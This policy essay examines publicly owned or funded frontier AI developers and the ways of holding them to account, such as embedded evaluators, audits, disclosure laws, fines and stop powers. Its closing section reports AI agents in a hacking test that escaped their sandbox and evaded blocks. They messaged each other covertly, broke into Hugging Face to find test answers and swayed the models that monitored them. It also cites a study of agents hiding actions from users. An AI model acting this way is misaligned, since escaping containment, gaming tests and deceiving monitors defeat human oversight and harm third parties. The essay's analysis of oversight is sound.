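Grants, purchase contracts and minority stakes leave a developer privately owned. Some reformers want the public to own the developer outright, so that no shareholder gains when it cuts corners on safety. A publicly owned developer would help only if it could reach the frontier or do useful work without reaching it, and if it could hire good researchers on public-sector salaries. Its value would also depend on whether it replaced private companies or became one more competitor.

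### What the frontier costs

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, on revenue of about $4.6 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that it spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, though revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion.

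Anthropic has promised to spend far more. The best-known figure comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and the October prospectus gave a higher total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Much of this is due years from now. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, which gave a figure of $518 billion or more over a decade. Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

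The US government spends about $200 billion a year on all research and development, according to the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). One company's commitments therefore equal about two and a half years of federal research and development spending, but comparing yearly figures is fairer.

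| Spending | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|
| All US federal research and development | $200 billion |
| Anthropic's commitments of $518 billion, spread evenly over ten years | $52 billion |
| Anthropic's computing, at the rate of spring 2026 | $22 billion |
| Los Alamos, the largest American nuclear weapons laboratory by budget | $5 billion |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | $1.5 billion |

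Congress could match Anthropic's present computing bill with about a ninth of the federal research budget. Taking that much from medical or defence research would be painful, but the United States could afford it. Few other countries could do the same alone. Even with the money, a new public developer could not get the chips immediately. Anthropic tells investors that the supply of computing power is the main limit on AI's growth, and the developer would be bidding against companies that have already reserved capacity for years ahead.

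### National laboratories

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and sets each laboratory's mission. The contractor, usually a university, a company or a partnership of the two, hires the staff and manages the work. The government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, part of which depends on a yearly performance grade.

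If the contractor does badly, the government can replace it and keep the laboratory open. In 1997 the energy secretary ended the contract at Brookhaven after radioactive tritium had leaked into the groundwater from a reactor's storage pool. The Los Alamos contract has changed hands twice. The University of California had run the laboratory since 1943, but after a series of management and security failures the Department of Energy opened the contract to other bidders. A partnership of the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other companies took over in 2006. In February 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground store in New Mexico. The government cut the partnership's fee for that year by about 90% and later declined to extend its contract. A new partnership started work in November 2018, on a five-year contract with options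 for five more years.

A government that owned an AI laboratory on these terms could cut the fee of an operator that broke a safety limit, and transfer the models, the chips and most of the staff to another operator. It has no such sanction over a private developer. But the new contractor arrived more than four years after the drum burst. The University of California also belonged to the partnership that won in 2018, which suggests that few organisations can do such work. Even fewer could do it for frontier AI, and the likeliest bidders would be the companies that the government was trying to replace.

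National laboratories currently lack the equipment to compete. El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer ranked the world's fastest in November 2024, has about 44,500 accelerator chips and cost roughly $600 million. That is within the range Barnett gives for training one frontier model, but the machine is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Even the weapons laboratories have become customers for AI, with OpenAI agreeing in January 2025 to install one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer.

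A national AI laboratory would be one more competitor unless Congress also stopped private companies from training frontier models. Congress did something similar in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave the government ownership of all fissile material and the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The nuclear monopoly was easy to impose because there was no private industry to abolish, whereas an AI monopoly would require the government to close or absorb some of the most valuable businesses in the world. Public ownership also did not end rivalry. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, which competed with Los Alamos for decades to design American warheads. Officials wanted the competition because they thought it produced better weapons.

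### Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic

Schneier and Sanders avoid the problem of catching up by starting with two companies already at the frontier. They argue that market incentives have captured both, despite their founders' promises. They also doubt that the companies can last. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. If investors conclude that they will never earn a good return, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn the companies into public agencies.

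Each company would be split in two. The research side would work like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The computing side would work like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. Investors and executives would get no generous payout. Congress has rescued a failing industry in a comparable way before. In 1976 it combined Penn Central and several other bankrupt railways into Conrail. The government spent roughly $7 billion on Conrail and sold it to private investors in 1987.

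Customers and investors have so far not rejected Anthropic. It made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, but by the spring of 2026 it earned more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, and investors bought shares in its November offering. AI shares fell during the autumn, which shows that investors could still change their minds.

If the government took over Anthropic, it would find computing capacity harder to acquire than research. Anthropic gets most of its capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so the state would acquire the researchers and models but few data centres to turn into a utility, and would have to buy or rent those separately. It could also inherit more than $400 billion in payment commitments, the part of the September total that Anthropic cannot cancel. Buying the company out of bankruptcy would be safer, because the buyer can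 usually leave unwanted contracts behind, but the suppliers would then bear the loss. Three of them develop rival models and would have reason to bid for the researchers.

The new agencies would start at the frontier but might not stay there, because Schneier and Sanders would limit training according to its cost and public benefit and would drop the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). This should appeal to anyone who wants AI to slow down. But Google, Meta and xAI would still be competing, and the takeover would happen only after investors had lost faith in the business, when the race would probably be slowing anyway. The plan would help least if the companies were thriving and moving too fast, which is the situation that worries safety advocates most.

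Support for a government project extends beyond the companies' critics. Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Socialists disagree about nationalisation. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls for going beyond the half share that Senator Sanders wants, and argues that executives who predict their products will destroy livelihoods have little ground to object to partial nationalisation. The same magazine's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) answers that employers use AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. Public ownership alone would not make AI safe either, because a model that escapes control is as dangerous in a public laboratory as in a private one. The laboratory's instructions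 would also have to change.

Some American socialists also support nationalisation because they think Washington cannot credibly promise China that it will slow AI development while private companies build the systems. They argue that existing AI bills are too weak for anyone to verify or enforce an international limit. In their view, the government would first need to place its own officials inside the companies, as it does with weapons contractors, or have a single public laboratory do all the frontier work.

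A government that cannot stop its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation, but it can gain the power to stop them without owning them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects privately owned reactors, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty likewise leaves AI chips with their owners and puts inspectors in the data centres. Ownership would let a minister order a halt without going to court, but Chinese officials might suspect a state AI laboratory of being a weapons programme and become less willing to slow their own AI development.

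### Non-profit laboratories independent of governments

In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI, proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries. They would receive public funding but remain independent of any one government, because a state that owned the only frontier laboratory could use it against its own citizens. Bengio worried that AI systems might escape human control and that people might use them to seize power, so the laboratories would work on defences against dangerous AI. If one laboratory failed or fell into the wrong hands, the others could still respond. He accepted that they might have to keep some results secret, since a published defence can help an attacker.

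In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal. Its first $30 million or so came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, rather than from the public funding Bengio had proposed. LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. Developers could use it as a guard that would estimate the chance of harm from each action an AI agent was about to take and block the action if the chance was too high.

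At Anthropic's rate of spending in the spring of 2026, $30 million would buy about half a day of computing. LawZero can test its method at that scale, but a guard much less capable than the agent it monitors will miss things. If the method works, LawZero will need either frontier-scale computing or a company willing to build the guard into its own systems. LawZero adds less to the race than another developer of agents would, though somebody else could take a strong Scientist AI and give it goals.

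A laboratory's independence also depends on how it is funded. A government that funds a laboratory through annual grants can punish it by not renewing them. Joint funding from several governments, or one large endowment, would give the scientists more protection. But they would then answer to their own trustees, and OpenAI's history shows how much can go wrong when a non-profit board is the main safeguard.

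### CERN, Intelsat and the European plans

Advocates of an international AI laboratory usually take CERN as their model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members, which contribute roughly in proportion to their national income and have one vote each on its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. The council approved the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, in 1994, and the collider started up in 2008. CERN could take 14 years because no company was trying to build one first. Sharing AI models as openly as CERN shares its results would also be dangerous, because anyone could copy them.

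Intelsat is a closer match in some ways because it ran a commercial service that mattered to national security. Eleven countries set it up in 1964 to carry telephone calls and television between continents by satellite. Members' votes depended on their investment. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with about 61% and also managed the system. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any one member's vote at 40%.

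Intelsat shows how a technological leader might agree to share control, since the United States had the largest say at first and gave some of it up as other countries joined. Members had to consult Intelsat before launching a competing international system, so the organisation was meant to replace rivals rather than operate alongside them. This restraint lasted only as long as the United States supported it. In 1984 President Reagan decided that separate American systems were in the national interest, private competitors followed, and Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001.

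A European laboratory would start much further behind. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports that a special envoy of the European Commission counted 59 leading models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimated that a serious attempt would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, funded mainly by the EU, its members and private partners. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the same research group estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips. The three-year budget works out to €10–12 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing, so it already looks too low.

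*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in September. Its senior council included Bengio, Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The strategy considers both building a European frontier developer and securing guaranteed access to foreign models, but concentrates on access because a successful European project would have "extremely high costs". According to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026), the strategy would have Europe commit €100 billion, attract €1.5 trillion from private investors, and raise its share of the world's computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030.

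Data centres on European soil would give Europe something to bargain with. The venture capitalist Judith Dada makes this case in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*. She argues that home-grown frontier models would take years and might still fail, so Europe should support serious attempts and insure against their failure by letting American companies build there in return for firm agreements on access. She would also bring in other countries that control part of the supply chain, such as South Korea, which makes specialised memory chips. This would be much cheaper for taxpayers than owning a developer, and it would not add another competitor at the frontier, though more computing capacity would help the existing ones. Its weak point, which the June order exposed, is that Washington could tell an American company to break the agreement.

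Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland nevertheless launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as pooling public computing capacity and private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* explains that the states will form a public consortium, which will be the shareholder of a non-profit company that hires researchers, chooses projects and allocates computing time. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing and engineering help. Work should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

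The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI. This equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with the 400,000 that 200,000 GB200 units would contain. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, using a full year's allocation to train a single model would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold. EFAI will spread the hours over many projects, and nobody has said whether enough chips will be in one place for a large training run.

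EFAI's founders plan to study models that predict how physical scenes change, new training methods, and simulations for science, rather than copy today's chatbots. This research is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. The founders could reach the frontier only if one of these approaches turned out to need much less computing than the current one. Their commitment to open science would then become a safety question, and they have not yet decided on what terms they will publish models or their weights.

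### Small public models

Switzerland has already built a public model, without trying to reach the frontier. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre in Lugano released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and methods. The training text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. The larger of Apertus's two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

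Training Apertus took about 6 million processor-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that computing would cost $12 million to $18 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the supercomputer itself. The training used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Apertus performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model from the year before, and was well behind the best commercial models of its time. Even so, the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would have stopped it.

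A publicly owned model would operate alongside private ones. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* describes a public option as a "counterbalance", a basic service whose price and ethical standards companies would have to match. Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People* points out that a state can provide this service without owning everything that goes into it, because it can rent or buy chips and computing. The difficulty is getting people to use it. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) concede in *An Alternative to Regulation* that a public model must compete with private ones or risk being irrelevant.

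The same paper makes a stronger case for small models. Vincent and colleagues think that building models gives public bodies practical experience they can't get from regulating at a distance, and that they keep this experience even if few people use the models. A state with a team that has trained a 70-billion-parameter model has people who know how to filter data, how training runs fail and how much a new method is likely to save. They would not know what happens only at the largest scale. But for the price of one mid-sized training run, a government would get much of the tacit knowledge that testing finished models does not teach, and it would add very little to the danger.

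Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* reports that the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source frontier model fluent in all 24 official EU languages. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*, only two of the 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations up to June 2025 came from Europe, both from the French company Mistral.

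### Whether researchers would come

Schneier and Sanders would bring AI researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. The ordinary American civil-service scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while Altman said in 2025 that Meta had been offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The plan is also stricter on pay than the national laboratories it is modelled on, because scientists at most of them work for a contractor that can pay above the civil-service scale. CERN's staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. EFAI will be a company that recruits its own researchers, so it should also have some freedom to set salaries, but it has not announced what it will pay.

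Some people will accept much less money for work they think matters. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An institute that tests models needs dozens or perhaps a few hundred such people. A frontier developer needs many more, for years, and competes for engineers who run huge training jobs as well as for people who worry about safety.

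The pay gap between public and private laboratories would narrow if AI companies' shares collapsed, since their researchers earn much of their pay in shares. A government would therefore find it easier to hire researchers if it took over a company after a crash than if it opened a laboratory during a boom. It could also remove private competition for researchers at home by banning private frontier training, but it could not stop them from moving to a country that still allowed it.

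## How to hold a funded developer to account

A public laboratory can take the same risks as a private company, so a government that pays for frontier AI needs power over the developer, whoever owns it. Accountability means that somebody can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the work and penalise those responsible. If one of these powers is missing, the others lose much of their value. For example, an evaluator who finds a danger but cannot stop the work has to rely on the developer to act on the finding.

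### Three questions

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard Rosenbacke and three colleagues, proposes three questions that a funder can ask any developer. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each answer to include a named person, a date when the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because a company that stops often may have watchful supervisors or careless engineers. They would rather know how many decisions changed after someone objected.

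Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea. But their central observation is easy to check. In October 2026 they could find no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

### Controls inside the company

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

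- The company monitors its models during training and use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no penalties and no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could apply very different standards and both say they had complied. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting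 but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say what it would do.

The accord leaves open who inside a company makes a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies write a record before each important decision, stating who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still undo the result. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the objectors' names. If something went wrong, reviewers would ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Judging people by results alone encourages them to avoid difficult cases, as surgeons can lower their death rates by refusing the sickest patients.

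They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking takes longer than building, a single team falls further behind with each model. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and one outside team needs four months to review each. The first review would end four months after its model was ready, and the fourth would end seven months after, by which time the developer would have finished two more models. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but every review would still end after the next model was ready.

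Slow checks do not prove that a model is dangerous, and a quick review can be a bad one. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that each developer state in advance which tests and incident reviews it must finish before it starts the next model. Any company could publish such a rule on its own, but it would fall behind if it followed the rule and its rivals did not.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators in his pacing plan to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic now has six evaluators from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow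 redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November are narrower. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research has six people for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in one very large training run. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which Amodei had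 listed as part of an evaluator's job.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI had accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety project, so they have a grievance, but the published terms support their complaint.

Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work even with good access. He argues that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that banks listen because they risk large fines. Evaluators invited by a company have neither a government mandate nor fines to back them up. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, he says, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, they will depend on the industry's money. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the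 accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, illustrates Karpf's worry. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has published a letter arguing that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. Anthropic has also discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own money, which would answer the part of Karpf's objection about pay.

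Defenders of a voluntary start can cite banking too. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and published what it found. Statutory supervision came later. But the clearing house could suspend or expel a bank, a serious penalty, so the example supports Karpf's point that supervision needs a sanction, though the sanction need not come from the state at first.

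The number of evaluators also matters. An American nuclear power station changes little from year to year, yet it normally has at least two resident inspectors from the federal regulator. A frontier developer changes its models and methods every few months. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and will spend most of their time keeping up.

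### Outside audits and investigations

An auditor visits a developer, applies a standard and reports, whereas an embedded evaluator stays. Both can miss things because the developer decides what they see. An auditor, however, can work for a regulator and examine several companies in the same way.

In May 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. The study documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR now wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. To find out why a model misbehaved, the researchers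 would need to run it and examine its training data. Knowing the cause matters more for later models than a list of incidents.

Amodei suggested in June that a government agency, or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects, could carry out the tests. Licensing private auditors would quickly give the state more testers, but developers could choose the most lenient one unless the regulator assigned auditors and the developers paid into a common fund. That fund would also be a better source of evaluators' salaries.

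### Disclosure laws and approval before release

Existing American laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a usual reporting deadline of 72 hours and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois passed a transparency law in 2026, with Anthropic's support.

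The European Union's rules go further. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. It can order a company to withdraw a model, but companies do not need its permission to release one. China does require companies to register public chatbots after a security assessment, though its reviewers have focused mostly on political content.

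The United States has no such requirement. An executive order of June 2026 created a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government early access to their models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week, and that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft bill. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has favoured an international monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency. None of these had become law by December.

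In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may fly. He would let the government block a model on only four grounds: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. His November essay widened the proposal to five principles, which Common Dreams summarises in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

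| Amodei's principle | What a developer would have to do | Closest thing in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally | Published safety frameworks in California; risk assessment in the EU |
| Testing and auditing | Pass independent tests, with the government able to block an unsafe model | Voluntary tests in the US and Britain; the EU's power to withdraw a model |
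| Embedded evaluators | Admit outsiders with access like an employee's | Voluntary agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor | A 14-day rule that Anthropic is testing on itself |
| Pacing the frontier | Meet set safety thresholds before advancing further | None |

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks that the waiting period is too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so the process would let companies carry on as before with official approval. This objection applies to every licensing scheme. A regulator can require the developer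 to prove that a model is safe and refuse approval when the evidence is unclear, but this only partly answers the objection. If the evidence were nearly always unclear, a strict regulator would refuse nearly every model, and licensing would amount to a pause.

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will back them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let officials block models only to prevent imminent catastrophe. If he is right, a funder should examine a developer's lobbying as well as its chief executive's writing.

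### Staged payments, fines and liability

A government that pays in stages can withhold the next payment when a developer breaks its promises. This costs almost nothing to administer, but it works only if the payment is larger than what the developer would lose by keeping its promise. Suppose a government grants $1 billion in four equal payments, and the developer must delay a model by two months to meet a safety condition. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the new model would have added a tenth to that revenue, the delay would cost about $770 million, three times the $250 million that the government could withhold. A developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue would lose less than $8 million from the same delay, so it would probably meet the condition.

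Fines have the same weakness. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the spring, California's $1 million maximum is about 11 minutes of revenue. The EU's limit is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, so the Commission could fine it at most around $138 million in 2026, a little more than a day's revenue at the spring rate. Next year's maximum will be much larger, but as long as the company keeps growing this fast, any fine will be based on revenue far below what it currently earns. A penalty based on the latest quarter would avoid this.

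Liability means paying for harm after it happens. Courts can already hold AI companies liable for carelessness under ordinary law. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed in October 2025 to rely on that law, require developers to publish their safety methods, and stop states from passing certain AI laws for three years while everyone learned more. Amodei also wants to keep liability, and says complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Both approaches leave a gap in the worst cases, since a lawsuit cannot compensate anyone for a disaster that bankrupts the company or kills the people who would have sued.

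Liability can also make companies less candid, because a frank report on an accident helps the people suing over it. American law deals with this in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident's cause from damages suits but letting the parties use its factual findings. A funder could treat the developer's incident reports similarly.

### The power to stop

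In December 2026 the European Commission, the US Commerce Department and OpenAI's foundation could each stop a frontier model in some circumstances, but no evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI could. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would create a way to shut down dangerous models.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an outside supervisor authority over a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. Concerns would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could order a brief emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and the company could appeal quickly.

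They would start with a contract and follow it with a law, because a developer told to stop years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. They also suggest that binding requirements to stop take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, so that no company is held back alone.

A government that funds one careful developer can bind only that developer by contract, which is a difficulty for the case for public funding. This is a reason to separate two kinds of stop. Halting agents that have escaped a test also protects the developer and is a small burden, so a funding agreement can require it immediately. A limit on the overall pace of development has to apply to every company, which requires a law or a joint agreement.

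A supervisor with the power to stop a developer may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and expressed concern for years, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record and explain their decisions not to act.

### Why the funder should not be the regulator

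In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible both for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and for deciding whether those stations were safe. The commission also paid for research and subsidised early reactors, so strict safety rules could delay its own programme. In 1971 a federal court ruled that it had not properly applied the new law on environmental review. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts questioned its rules for the emergency cooling that keeps a damaged reactor from melting.

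Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and development. The regulator received its own research office, so it could check the industry's claims without building power stations. The regulator now recovers most of its budget from mandatory industry fees, an arrangement close to the common fund that AI evaluators need.

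The split did not change attitudes at once. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the abolished agency.

The consultants of 1946 wanted one authority to both build and police, but that authority would have had no private industry to encourage. The research office addressed their concern about expertise with much less risk.

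American AI policy puts several roles back together in the Commerce Department, which negotiated the government's stake in Intel, houses CAISI and issued the June order against Anthropic. If the department also paid an AI developer, the same secretary would be responsible for the developer's success, its safety tests and any decision to stop it. It would be safer for one body to choose and pay the developer, and for another, with its own budget and leaders on fixed terms, to certify that each safety condition had been met. The paying body would then have no power to waive a test.

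### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what each mechanism might have done. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a supposedly closed environment. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the models had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI blocked that route, but agents found others through May and June. They also exchanged messages between tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

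In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* says the managers who dealt with it did not know that the agents had been communicating, or what that meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, but within days the agents set up a new place to exchange messages. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a test, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI understood the significance of the May activity only after an audit in July.

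The company has since said that early signals could have led to an earlier response. According to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company's Confidential Info*, the company's report says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from the company whose monitoring failed. An earlier alert would also have done little good if the people who received it did not know about the events of May.

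| Mechanism | Earliest it could have helped | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Late May | A rule that an escape halts the tests until somebody explains it |
| Embedded evaluator | Late May | An evaluator with access to incident logs |
| Report to a regulator within 15 days | About 10 June | A legal duty that clearly covered an escape without injuries |
| Outside stop authority | Late May, if somebody told its holder | Anyone with the authority |
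| Approval before release | Not at all, for the main model | OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the work |
| Outside investigation | August, after the breach | Access to more than one week of events |
| Staged payments and liability | Only by making OpenAI more careful beforehand | A public funding agreement; a certain penalty |

The approval row matters because much of the debate is about releases. Amodei's first principle would cover models that a company uses only internally, but a licence to sell a model would not have applied to this one. California's duty to report might not have applied either. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued in May that it did not.

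Hindsight makes embedded evaluators look more useful in this case than they might have been. OpenAI's own staff had full access and still took about two months to understand the first signs they saw. An outsider with no deadline to meet might have asked better questions, or might have accepted the explanation that engineers had closed the gap. Evaluators' tools can be misled too. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI models METR used to analyse the agents' records were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

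The investigation afterwards shows how the terms of access can limit what outsiders learn. OpenAI let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, for a few days. It limited them to the week of the attack, so they could not study the weeks in which the company had missed its chances. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more frightening than the attack.

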